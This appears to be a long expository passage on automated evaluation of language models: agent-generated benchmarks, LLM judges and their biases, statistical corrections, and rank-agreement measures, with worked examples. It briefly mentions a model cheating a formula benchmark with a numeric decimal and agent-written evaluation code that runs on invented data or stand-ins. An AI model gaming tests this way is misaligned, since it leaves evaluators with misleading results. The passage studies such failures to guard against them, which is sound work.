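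The same code gives a rough measure of difficulty, based on how few of the possible time slots satisfy every condition. GPT-4o's success rate fell as this measure rose, which suggests that it does reflect difficulty.

Butt and colleagues also generated tasks that ask for a long text with conditions on its content, such as mentioning a topic in a particular paragraph. Code can't easily check these conditions, so a language model did most of the checking. It judged 73% of the writing tasks feasible, while code judged 93% of the calendar tasks feasible. The writing figure was lower partly because the generation agent tended to write conditions that contradicted each other. The system drops tasks that fail a check, but this only helps if the check is right. When two people reviewed 50 writing tasks, the model's judgments of feasibility matched theirs 76% of the time. Butt and colleagues call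 the model-based checks reliable, which seems generous for this one, because if about three-quarters of the tasks were feasible, a check that approved every task would have matched the reviewers about as often.

People also contributed more to the design than the division into agents might suggest. The researchers supplied five of the eight conditions that could be placed on a meeting, three in the original instructions and two when they reviewed the plan. The planning agent proposed the other three. The researchers also reviewed the code and the prompts before running them.

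### EvalAgent's written skills

A developer who reviews every plan needs to know how to evaluate models. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) tried to write down some of this knowledge. Their system, EvalAgent, is built on the coding assistant Claude Code. It receives the source code of an AI agent, such as a trip planner, and writes code to evaluate records of what that agent did.

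EvalAgent loads packages of material, called "evaluation skills", at the stages where they are relevant. Some contain step-by-step instructions, such as choosing a few metrics that each capture a different aspect of behaviour, and following the plan without adding to it. Others contain reusable code for reading the records, and templates for plans and reports. A lookup tool fetches current documentation for the libraries that the evaluation code uses.

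To measure success, Zhou and colleagues introduced Eval@1, the share of evaluations that run without errors and give meaningful results on the first attempt. Code that always reports zero counts as a failure. So does code that runs on invented data, or that treats the agent's own output as the correct answer. They tried each method on 20 agents, with one general and one specific request for each, which makes 40 evaluations. These were the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

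| Method | Eval@1 |
|---|---|
| Single prompt | 17.5% |
| Coding assistant with source code only | 60% |
| Coding assistant with source code and records | 35% |
| The same, with a planning stage | 30% |
| EvalAgent: the same, with planning and skills | 65% |

The headline rise from 17.5% to 65% is measured against a single prompt. EvalAgent succeeded 26 times out of 40 (65%), while a coding assistant with only the source code succeeded 24 times (60%). Zhou and colleagues explain that some of those 24 evaluations ran on simple stand-ins instead of the agent's real behaviour. This is odd, because their definition of Eval@1 should have counted such cases as failures.

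The fall to 30% without the skills is better evidence that the skills help, because the rest of the procedure stays the same. Much of the benefit may come from the documentation lookup. When Zhou and colleagues removed only that, Eval@1 fell to 20%, lower than with no skills at all. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, removing it lowered Eval@1 only from 62.5% to 47.5%, so the other skills seem to help that model more. Many of the remaining failures look easy to fix. With Sonnet, 9 of the 14 came from a mismatch with one library's default setting, and correcting it would raise Eval@1 to an estimated 87.5%.

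The skills also seem to improve what the code measures. The version with a planning stage but no skills scored travel itineraries by searching for 30 action verbs, so a remark that the museum was closed could score as well as a detailed plan for visiting it. In a blind comparison, three experts preferred EvalAgent in 79.5% of their judgments and this version in 10%, with ties in the rest.

The experts compared the relevance of the metrics and the quality of the plans and code, and Eval@1 measures whether the code works. An evaluation could do well on both and still give wrong marks.

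### When does marking need a judge?

A verifier is enough when code can check whether a response is right, even if many different responses would be right. This covers finding a meeting time, factoring a number and most program repairs.

Sometimes code can check the result but not whether the model followed the rules. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes a benchmark that asks for exact formulas. A model could cheat by computing the value numerically and returning a long decimal. Code therefore checks the mathematics, and a language model inspects each submission for forbidden shortcuts.

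A verifier written by an agent may also test something slightly different from the question. For its combinatorics problems, *ComBench* (2026) uses a language model to compare the original problem and reference answer with the verifier's code. If the code no longer checks the same claim, it goes back for rewriting. Benchmark Factory also runs tests on its graders.

Essays and proofs in ordinary prose usually need a judge. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, gives the judge a correct reference proof that the model being tested doesn't get. It runs the judge four times on each proof and accepts the proof if at least three verdicts are favourable. The reference should help a good deal, since the judge doesn't have to find the proof itself. Repeating the judgement probably helps less, because the same model may overlook the same gap every time.

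People can check a judge by marking a random sample of the same responses without seeing its verdicts, much as Lu and colleagues' survey participants did for Automated Capability Discovery. Comparing the two sets of marks gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of correct responses it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of incorrect responses it fails. Both are needed because a judge that passes every response has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

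A judge has to be checked with the same prompt it uses in the real evaluation. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) had a judge mark the same set of answers to questions about videos, changing only the example verdicts in its prompt. When most of the examples were acceptances, measured accuracy rose by up to 26.8 points. A similar excess of rejections did not have this effect. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the experiment covered only one judge. Judges can also be overconfident in answers from their own model family, as *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) notes.

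### A study of 21 judges

The most extensive evidence comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), who tested 21 judges from nine providers in *Reliability without Validity* and collected about 541,000 judgments. In each item, the judge had to pick the better of two responses. The items came from three hand-made benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labelled with experts' preferences, JudgeBench has 350 items in which one response is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a better and a worse response. Norman and colleagues measured agreement with the human labels, consistency across repeated runs, and whether the order or length of the responses affected the verdict.

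They argue for reporting Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If people pass 90% of responses, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than its ordinary agreement. Chance can't explain so large a gap, though Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance. MT-Bench has three labels (first better, second better, tie). If they were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and a judge with 85% agreement would have a kappa of about 0.78, but the reported values are near 0.48. More likely, the agreement figure leaves out the pairs people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. The judges may be fairly good at spotting the better response and poor at recognising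 ties. On RewardBench, where one response is always better, the average gap was only about 10 points.

The change in rankings between benchmarks is more worrying:

| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench (rank) | Kappa on JudgeBench (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2nd) | 0.875 (1st) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3rd) | 0.545 (13th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) |
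| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) |

Some of this movement is probably noise, because all 21 judges score between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places. But Llama's kappa fell a lot, from 0.465 to 0.283, while most of the other judges did better on JudgeBench. A judge that predicts people's preferences well may be bad at recognising correct answers, so an evaluator has to check it on the kind of task it will mark.

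A judge can also be consistent but biased, in which case rerunning it would mostly reproduce the bias. When Norman and colleagues repeated the same items, Qwen 3 8B was among the most consistent judges, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But it favoured one position, choosing the response there about 69% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders.

The study has two limits as evidence about automated evaluators. It tested comparisons between two responses, while an automated evaluator often marks one response against a key. It also switched off reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, which may have made some of them worse judges.

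### Correcting a judge with a few human marks

People can correct for a biased judge by marking a random sample of the responses. Suppose a judge passes 70% of 1,000 responses. People mark a random 100 of them and pass 64%, while the judge passes 72% of the same 100. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all the responses is 70 − 8 = 62%.

This method is called prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula for pass-or-fail marks, which in plain notation is:

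corrected pass rate = J − (j − h)

J is the judge's pass rate on the large set, j is its pass rate on the human-marked sample, and h is the human pass rate on that sample. The standard error of this estimate is approximately:

SE = √[ J(1 − J)/n + (d − (j − h)²)/m ]

Here n is the number of responses in the large set, m is the number that people marked, and d is the share of the marked responses on which the judge and the people disagreed. Suppose the judge passed 10 responses that people failed and failed 2 that people passed. Then d is 0.12, and the standard error is √[0.21/1,000 + (0.12 − 0.0064)/100], or about 3.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 55% to 69%. The formula assumes that the human-marked responses are separate from the 1,000, but the overlap makes little difference here.

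The human marks alone would give 64%, plus or minus about 9 points. Combining them with the judge's marks gives a corrected estimate of 62%, plus or minus about 7. The judge's marks alone would give 70%, plus or minus 3, which looks more precise but excludes the corrected estimate. More marks from the judge would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small human sample. Having the judge mark 10,000 responses would narrow the interval to about 6.7 points on either side, while having people mark 400 would narrow it to about 4.4.

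A bad judge can make the estimate worse than using no judge. If it had passed 22 responses that people failed and failed 14 that people passed, it would still be 8 points too generous overall, but the interval would widen to about 12 points on either side. A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

corrected pass rate = h + λ(J − j)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human marks. Chen and colleagues derive the weight λ that minimises the uncertainty. For the first judge in the example, it is about 0.72, which gives an estimate of 62.6%, plus or minus 6.7 points.

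Another correction, described in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity:

corrected pass rate = (J + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the judge passed 62 of the 64 responses that people passed and failed 26 of the 36 that people failed, so this method gives about 61%. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has less uncertainty than this method in large samples.

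Judge scores need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that, for many measures of agreement, tests on raw judge scores gave the most false positives when agreement was almost perfect. This may be because a very consistent judge has little random error to mask a small bias, so the bias looks like a real difference. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human marks, but the example above shows how imprecise the results can be even with 100.

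Comparing models is harder, because a judge may be more accurate on one model's responses than on another's. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but marks from the judge, Mistral Large, placed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared estimate of the judge's sensitivity and specificity increased the error, placing Gemma 33 points behind. PPI++, using separate human marks for each model, placed Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and the confidence interval still did not include the true difference.

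This was an extreme case, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity on Gemma's answers added up to only 1.09, and random guessing would give 1. But the shared correction also failed on mathematics questions, where the judge did better. It put Gemma clearly behind when the two models were almost equal. An evaluator that ranks ten models therefore needs human marks for all ten, or 1,000 marks at 100 per model.

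## How is agreement with a hand-made benchmark measured?

To compare a generated test with a hand-made benchmark, an evaluator runs the same models on both and measures how closely the results match. Several statistics can do this, and they can give quite different impressions of the same results. Suppose five models get these scores:

| Model | Hand-made benchmark | Generated test | Difference |
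|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 66% | −14 |
| B | 70% | 68% | −2 |
| C | 60% | 55% | −5 |
| D | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| E | 40% | 52% | +12 |

The reference ranking is A, B, C, D, E. The generated test ranks the models B, A, C, E, D, swapping A with B and D with E.

### Comparing the order of the models

Pairwise accuracy is the share of model pairs that the generated test and the reference benchmark put in the same order. Five models, A to E, make ten pairs, so if the tests disagree only on A against B and on D against E, pairwise accuracy is 0.8. Random guessing would average 0.5. If two models tie on the generated test but not on the reference, *EvalBuilder* counts the pair as wrong.

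Kendall's tau uses the same counts on a scale from −1 to 1:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If 8 of 10 pairs are in the same order and 2 are reversed, Kendall's tau is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. A tau of 1 means an identical order, and −1 means an exact reversal. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, points out that (τ + 1) / 2 gives the share of pairs in the right order, which is exact when there are no ties. A tau of 0.6 is therefore the same result as a pairwise accuracy of 0.8, though it may sound worse.

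Spearman's rho compares each model's rank on the two tests:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In this formula, n is the number of models, d is the number of places a model moves, and Σd² is the sum of the squared moves. Four models move one place each, so rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Squaring makes large moves count for more. If the generated test had instead ranked A third rather than first and kept the others in order, two pairs would still be wrong and tau would still be 0.6, but rho would fall to 0.7. Rho is usually higher than tau for the same results, so a threshold such as 0.7 is stricter for tau.

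All three statistics are unaffected by the size of the gaps between scores. B beats A by only 2 points on the generated test, but a 30-point reversal of the same pair would have counted the same.

### Comparing the scores

Pearson correlation measures how close the scores on the two tests come to lying on a straight line when plotted against each other. It is 0.88 in the example. It would still be 0.88 if every score on the generated test were halved, because the steepness of an upward-sloping line doesn't affect it. It is also sensitive to models with extreme scores. Adding a sixth model that scores 5% on both tests would raise it to 0.95, although the tests would agree no better about the original five.

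Three other statistics compare the scores directly:

- Mean absolute error is the average size of the differences, ignoring their signs. It is (14 + 2 + 5 + 0 + 12) / 5 = 6.6 points.
- Signed bias is the average difference with the signs kept. It is −1.8 points, so the generated test is slightly harder on average.
- The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the models' scores on the generated test divided by that on the reference. It is 7.4 / 14.1, or about 0.52, so the models are only about half as far apart.

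The bias can be small even when individual errors are large, because errors in opposite directions cancel out, as those for A and E nearly do here. The spread ratio doesn't depend on the order of the models, so it would be 1 even if the generated test exactly reversed the reference scores. The mean absolute error can also be small when the ranking is useless, if the models' scores are close together. If five models scored 62, 61, 60, 59 and 58 on the reference and the generated test reversed those scores, the mean absolute error would be only 2.4 points.

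A biased or compressed scale matters less if an evaluator reports only a ranking, and rankings can be much easier to reproduce than scores. Ndzomga predicted AI agents' full scores on eight benchmarks from a subset of the tasks. With the best way of choosing tasks, rho stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in every type of trial. R², which measures how well the predictions match the actual scores, fell from 0.90 in the easiest type to 0.54 in the hardest. On one web-browsing benchmark, rho was above 0.90 although R² was negative, meaning that predicting the average score for every agent would have been more accurate. However, the subset was part of the benchmark it was compared with, which guarantees some agreement. A generated test made of new tasks doesn't have this advantage.

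### Could the agreement be luck?

With only five models, a rho of 0.8 is weak evidence of agreement. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, and eight of those orders have a rho of at least 0.8: the one that matches the reference exactly, the four that swap one pair of neighbours, and the three that swap two separate pairs of neighbours. A random order would therefore do this well 6.7% of the time. A pairwise accuracy of at least 0.8 is even easier to reach by chance, since 14 of the 120 orders have it. With three models, a random order would match the reference perfectly one time in six.

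*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) uses exact counts like these for groups of up to ten models, because the usual approximate formulas don't work for so few models. Beating a random order is easy, because almost any sensible test will put a very strong model above a very weak one, even if it measures a different ability from the reference.

A confidence interval shows how imprecise a correlation is. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), the ranking of eight models correlated with their MMLU ranking with a rho of 0.643, but the 95% interval ran from −0.11 to 0.93. The same formula gives roughly −0.28 to 0.99 for the five models in the example. Using more models can make the interval much narrower. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) compared small versions of three collections of search tasks with the originals, using 18 to 24 models, and its intervals had lower ends between 0.88 and 0.92 and upper ends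 above 0.99.

A simpler check is to recompute rho with one model left out at a time. In the example, leaving out C lowers rho from 0.8 to 0.6, while leaving out any other model keeps it at 0.8. *FLARE* (2026) did this with eight models on several datasets. On one dataset where the models' scores were close together, rho ranged from 0.143 to 0.607 depending on which model was left out.

### Sampling error

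A model's score also depends on which tasks happen to be in the test. If the tasks are a random sample of all the tasks that could have been there, the standard error of the score is:

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. A model that scores 70% on 50 tasks has a standard error of √(0.21/50), or about 6.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 83%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

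In the example, suppose the generated test has 100 tasks. The scores of A and B then each have a standard error of about 4.7 points. If the two models had attempted different tasks, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(4.7² + 4.7²), or about 6.6 points. They attempted the same tasks, though, so an evaluator can use a paired comparison, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends wherever practicable. This uses the difference between the two models on each task, so tasks that are easy or hard for both no longer add to the error. For pass-or-fail marks, the formula becomes:

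SE of the gap = √[(d − g²)/n]

Here d is the share of tasks on which exactly one of the two models succeeds, and g is the gap between their scores. If B alone solves 12 tasks and A alone solves 10, then d is 0.22, g is 0.02 and the standard error is about 4.7 points. B's lead is 2 points, plus or minus 9, so either model could be better. An evaluator would need about 4,300 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points between models like these.

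People often have only the published scores and can't compare models task by task. They can instead use a rule of thumb from Wang (2025), who compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. On many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as that of one model's score, as it is in this example.

Repeated attempts can reduce the error further. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. For two typical models scoring around 50%, the gap has to be about 11 points to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison and about 8 in a paired one. If the evaluator also averages many attempts at each task, 2 to 4 points can be enough. Averaging removes the error from varying responses, but not the error from having a limited set of tasks.

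These formulas are less reliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many tests and found that, with 100 tasks, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The usual interval fails when a model solves every task, because p(1 − p) is then 0 and the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions. For a model that solves all 20 tasks in a test, the Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 100%.

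### When generated tasks are near-copies

Automated evaluators often write one template and fill it with different numbers, which can make a test look much more precise than it is. A thousand questions about adding days to a date may all depend on the same skill, so a model with that skill will pass nearly all of them.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect with school mathematics problems and one small model. When each test had 100 problems from 100 templates, the model's score varied between tests with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. The usual 95% intervals stayed about as wide as before, so they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

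The formula that Kohli used to count a panel's independent votes has a counterpart for tasks, which comes from survey research:

effective tasks = n / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

Here m is the number of tasks per template, and c is the correlation between a model's results on two tasks from the same template. Qiu estimated c at 0.74, so the 100 problems from ten templates were equivalent to 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 13, independent problems. The effect is weaker when tasks from one source are less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, drawing 40 tasks from two software projects instead of from the whole benchmark raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

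### Bootstrap intervals

No simple formula covers how errors in many scores affect a rank correlation. An evaluator can use the bootstrap instead, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the test's 100 tasks, allowing repeats, so that some tasks appear twice and others not at all.
2. Score every model on this new set and calculate rho with the reference.
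3. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The evaluator has to score every model on the same resampled tasks to keep the comparison paired. It should also resample the reference benchmark's tasks, since those scores contain errors too. If several tasks share a template, it should resample whole templates, although Qiu found that the intervals were still too narrow with only ten templates.

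Resampling tasks shows how much the result depends on the tasks, but the evaluator has to resample the models to see how much it depends on the choice of models. *Is Capability a Liability?* resamples the models 10,000 times for each correlation. An agreement figure can have a narrow interval over tasks and a very wide one over models, especially when there are only five to ten models.

### Why perfect agreement is impossible

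Two tests of the same ability would still disagree sometimes about which model is better, because each has its own sampling error. Suppose model A is truly 2 points better than model B, and each test measures the gap with a standard error of 4.7 points. A then scores higher on each test about 66% of the time. Both tests rank A first 44% of the time and B first 11% of the time, so they agree only 55% of the time.

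The standard formula for this effect is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in models' scores that comes from real differences between the models rather than noise. If two tests have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, their observed correlation can be expected to reach at most √(R₁ × R₂), even if their true correlation is 1. This limit is called the agreement ceiling.

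An evaluator can estimate reliability by splitting the hand-made benchmark's tasks into two random halves, scoring every model on each half, and correlating the two sets of scores across the models. Suppose this correlation is 0.80. A half is noisier than the whole benchmark, so the evaluator applies the Spearman–Brown correction:

R = 2r / (1 + r) = 1.6 / 1.8 ≈ 0.89

A generated test with no noise of its own could then be expected to reach a correlation of √0.89, or about 0.94. Real generated tests are noisy too, which lowers this ceiling. If a test's two halves correlate at only 0.54, its reliability is about 0.70 and the ceiling is √(0.89 × 0.70), or about 0.79. An observed correlation of 0.75 would be close to that ceiling, but sampling error alone would be unlikely to explain a correlation of 0.40.

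*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses this reasoning to interpret low correlations. It tested whether irrelevant text changed different models' answers to the same questions, and found correlations near zero between models. On one benchmark, noise would have shrunk a true correlation by at most a quarter, so a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as at least 0.22, and noise alone couldn't explain the result. Noise was a bigger problem in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compared AI judges with workers' ratings, averaged by occupation. Two halves of the workers' ratings correlated at only 0.049, which limits the correlation between judges and workers to about 0.30. A low correlation would therefore reveal little about the judges.

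The ceiling is only an estimate. A single split can be misleading by chance, so *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split its survey respondents 1,000 times. It also notes that both formulas are approximate for rank correlations. An evaluator splitting a benchmark should put tasks from the same template or project in the same half, or the halves will look more independent than they are. The evaluator must also calculate the ceiling and the agreement figure on the same models, because reliability is lower when the models' scores are close together.

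Comparing two halves of a benchmark doesn't reveal faults that affect both. If a verifier rejects a date format that one model often uses, that model loses marks in each half. The halves will still agree well, so the benchmark will look more reliable than it is.

### How the choice of models and benchmark changes the result

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* is the most detailed study of these comparisons, which Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) call benchmark agreement testing. They analysed more than 50 benchmarks, with results up to January 2024, and found that agreement depended heavily on choices that researchers often make without explanation.

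Measured agreement depends partly on which benchmark researchers choose as the reference, so the same test can show high or mediocre agreement. AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, agreed closely with Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses. It agreed much less with MT-Bench, although people generally regard MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as measuring similar abilities.

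Measured agreement also depends on how many models the comparison includes. Kendall's tau between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 as that number varied, and small groups of models gave very unstable results. Perlitz and colleagues mention a generated benchmark that its developers validated with only six models.

Agreement is lower when the models being compared have similar ability, because small errors can change their order. Perlitz and colleagues found lower correlations for models with neighbouring ranks than for random groups of the same size, especially when the groups were small. They also report that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three models.

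In the worked example, the choice of models changes the figures considerably. If an evaluator adds five much weaker models that both tests rank last and in the same order, there are still two wrong pairs, but now out of 45. Pairwise accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.96 and rho from 0.80 to 0.98. If the evaluator keeps only the top three models, pairwise accuracy falls to 0.67. The generated test is the same in all three cases, and someone choosing between A and B would still get a different answer from each benchmark.

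Perlitz and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Combine several suitable benchmarks into one reference by averaging win rates. A model's win rate on a benchmark is the share of other models it beats, so a model that beats all four others on one benchmark and three of four on another averages 0.875.
- Use at least ten models, chosen at random from the full range of sizes and types.
- Report agreement separately for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models, so that readers can see how well the test separates similar ones.
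- Judge whether agreement is high by comparing it with how well other benchmarks agree with the same reference, instead of using a fixed threshold.

The last recommendation uses a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. If existing benchmarks have an average tau of 0.70 with the combined reference and a standard deviation of 0.10, a new test with a tau of 0.60 has a z-score of −1. A z-score is fairer than a fixed threshold because it accounts for how hard the models are to separate. But it is relative, so a test can pass just because the other benchmarks agree poorly with the combined reference.

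Combining benchmarks works best for tests of general ability. A narrow test such as date arithmetic may have only one or two suitable references, and adding unrelated benchmarks would make the combined ranking more stable but less relevant. Perlitz and colleagues note that unreliable scores limit how far benchmarks can agree, but they don't estimate the limit. Splitting each benchmark in half would be one way to estimate it.

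### Benchmark²

A test can also be checked for problems that a correlation doesn't reveal. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, propose three measures, with thresholds for each:

| Measure | What it measures | Good | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking consistency | Average tau with other benchmarks in the same field | Above 0.7 | Below 0.4 |
| Discriminability | How far apart the models' scores are | Above 0.4 | Below 0.2 |
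| Capability alignment | How rarely a smaller model solves a task that a larger one from the same family fails | Above 0.6 | Below 0.4 |

Their formula for discriminability is:

discriminability = (standard deviation / mean) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart)

In the worked example, this gives about 0.24 for the hand-made benchmark and 0.11 for the generated test, which would count as poor. However, dividing by the mean favours hard tests. If every model scored 40 points lower on the hand-made benchmark, the gaps between them would be the same, but discriminability would rise from 0.24 to 0.71. The formula also does not account for the number of tasks, so a gap of more than 2 points counts even on a test where a single task is worth more than 2 points.

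Capability alignment starts from the inversion rate, which is how often a smaller model succeeds and a larger one fails when two models from the same family attempt the same task:

capability alignment = e^(−12 × inversion rate)

An inversion rate of up to about 4% is therefore good, and one above about 8% is poor. Many inversions may indicate broken tasks or wrong answer keys, and an evaluator can check for inversions without a reference benchmark. But inversions also happen by chance. If the larger model solves a sound task on 90% of attempts and the smaller one on 50%, the larger model will fail while the smaller one succeeds 5% of the time. That gives a score of 0.55, which counts as only acceptable. Very hard tests have an advantage on this measure, because a small model that solves almost nothing can't cause many inversions.

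Qian and colleagues applied the measures to 15 benchmarks, using 11 models from four families. Thirteen had a ranking consistency of at least 0.70, but some of the models were more than 40 times larger than others, which makes consistent rankings easier to achieve. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had the lowest consistency (0.52) but the highest combined score. The competition's two exams that year had only 30 questions in total, so each question was worth more than 3 percentage points. The low consistency may be mostly noise, and the high combined score is probably partly due to the competition's difficulty.

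They then used discriminability and capability alignment to select the best 35% or so of the tasks. The ranking of models on these tasks had a tau of 0.93 with the ranking on the full benchmarks, compared with 0.91 (standard deviation 0.04) for randomly selected tasks. The selected tasks spread the models out more, raising discriminability from 0.34 to 0.47, but random selection preserved the ranking almost as well. A generated test should therefore be compared with a random sample of hand-made tasks before anyone credits its design.

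### A short protocol

Someone who wants to compare a generated test with a hand-made benchmark could follow these steps:

1. Decide in advance whether the test is meant to reproduce a ranking or actual scores, and choose reference benchmarks that cover the same ability.
2. Pick at least ten models across the range of interest, including some that played no part in building the test.
3. Run every model on both tests, several times if possible, and keep the result for each task.
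4. Report pairwise accuracy or tau for rankings. If the scores matter, add mean absolute error, signed bias and the spread ratio.
5. Bootstrap over tasks and, separately, over models. Keep tasks that share a template together.
6. Split both tests in half many times to estimate the agreement ceiling, and report it next to the observed correlation.
7. Repeat the comparison for models with neighbouring ranks. When testing many pairs for real differences, correct for the number of comparisons, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. Ten models make 45 pairs, so about two would look significantly different by chance at the usual 5% level even if all the models were equal.
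8. Draw random samples of hand-made tasks, as many as the generated test has, and see how well they agree with the remaining hand-made tasks. If they agree better than the generated test does, running a sample of the old benchmark would reproduce its ranking more accurately.

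## Do generated tests rank models as hand-made ones do?

Generated tests sometimes rank models as hand-made ones do. Questions written by a language model can rank models almost identically to a human-written test on the same documents. But when agents write short tasks to replace a benchmark of long programming jobs, the resulting rankings have so far matched the benchmark's little better than chance.

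### Recreating two reading tests

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4-Turbo recreate two tests that crowdworkers had written about Wikipedia passages. DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as comparing or adding numbers from the passage. CondaQA tests negation. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterwards. In an edited version, the guitar burns too. CondaQA repeats each question with edited passages so that a model can't do well just by reacting to the wording.

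GPT-4-Turbo did badly with the crowdworkers' instructions, so Gill and colleagues wrote new prompts, had the model produce several questions per passage, and used further model calls to filter them. One of the researchers then judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid, in samples of 100 or slightly more. Other researchers compared generated CondaQA questions with the human-written ones, and passed 64.5% of the generated questions and 58.1% of the human-written ones.

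Generating the questions cost far less than crowdsourcing, but checking them was expensive. The team reviewed 421 questions and 926 edits by hand, and paid $1,744 for 1,242 answers from people to establish the answer key. Five models then took both versions of each test:

| Model | DROP, human | DROP, generated | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 |
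| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |

Every model scored higher on the generated versions, by an average of 21 points on DROP and 7 on CondaQA. The DROP figure probably exaggerates the difference, because the human-written questions in this comparison were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test set, close to its 84.8 on the generated questions. Gill and colleagues also discarded generated questions on which fewer than two of three people agreed, which may have removed some hard ones.

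The generated DROP questions ranked all ten pairs of models in the same order as the original questions. The generated CondaQA questions did so for only four pairs, and GPT-4o moved from last place to first. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't reliably replace human-written ones even for comparing models. That seems too strong for DROP, and the CondaQA result is noisy. With 59 generated questions, each is worth 1.7 points, so o3-mini, Llama and GPT-4-Turbo were only one question apart. Llama fell from first (51.2%) to last (36.4%) on a stricter measure that requires a correct answer for all four versions of a passage, but this comparison used only 44 generated questions.

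### Questions from the same documents

Majurski and Matuszek (2025) made a larger comparison in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*. Their software splits a document into sections. A language model then lists topics in each section and writes one question per topic, with an answer and a justification.

They tried this on 12 existing question-answering datasets, taking 100 passages from each. Every passage already had a human-written question. Many of these made no sense without the passage ("What day was the game played on?"), so a language model rewrote them and added wrong options for the multiple-choice version. The researchers then compared 13 models' scores on the human and generated questions. They calculated rank correlations from each model's average across the datasets, and accuracy correlations (Pearson) from its score on each dataset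 separately. The results depended heavily on which model wrote the questions:

| Question writer | Rank correlation, multiple choice | Rank correlation, open-ended | Accuracy correlation, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.923 | 0.676 | 0.823 |
| Five writers combined | 0.907 | 0.610 | 0.743 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.885 | 0.852 | 0.733 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.753 | 0.456 | 0.276 |
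| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.253 | 0.418 | 0.544 |

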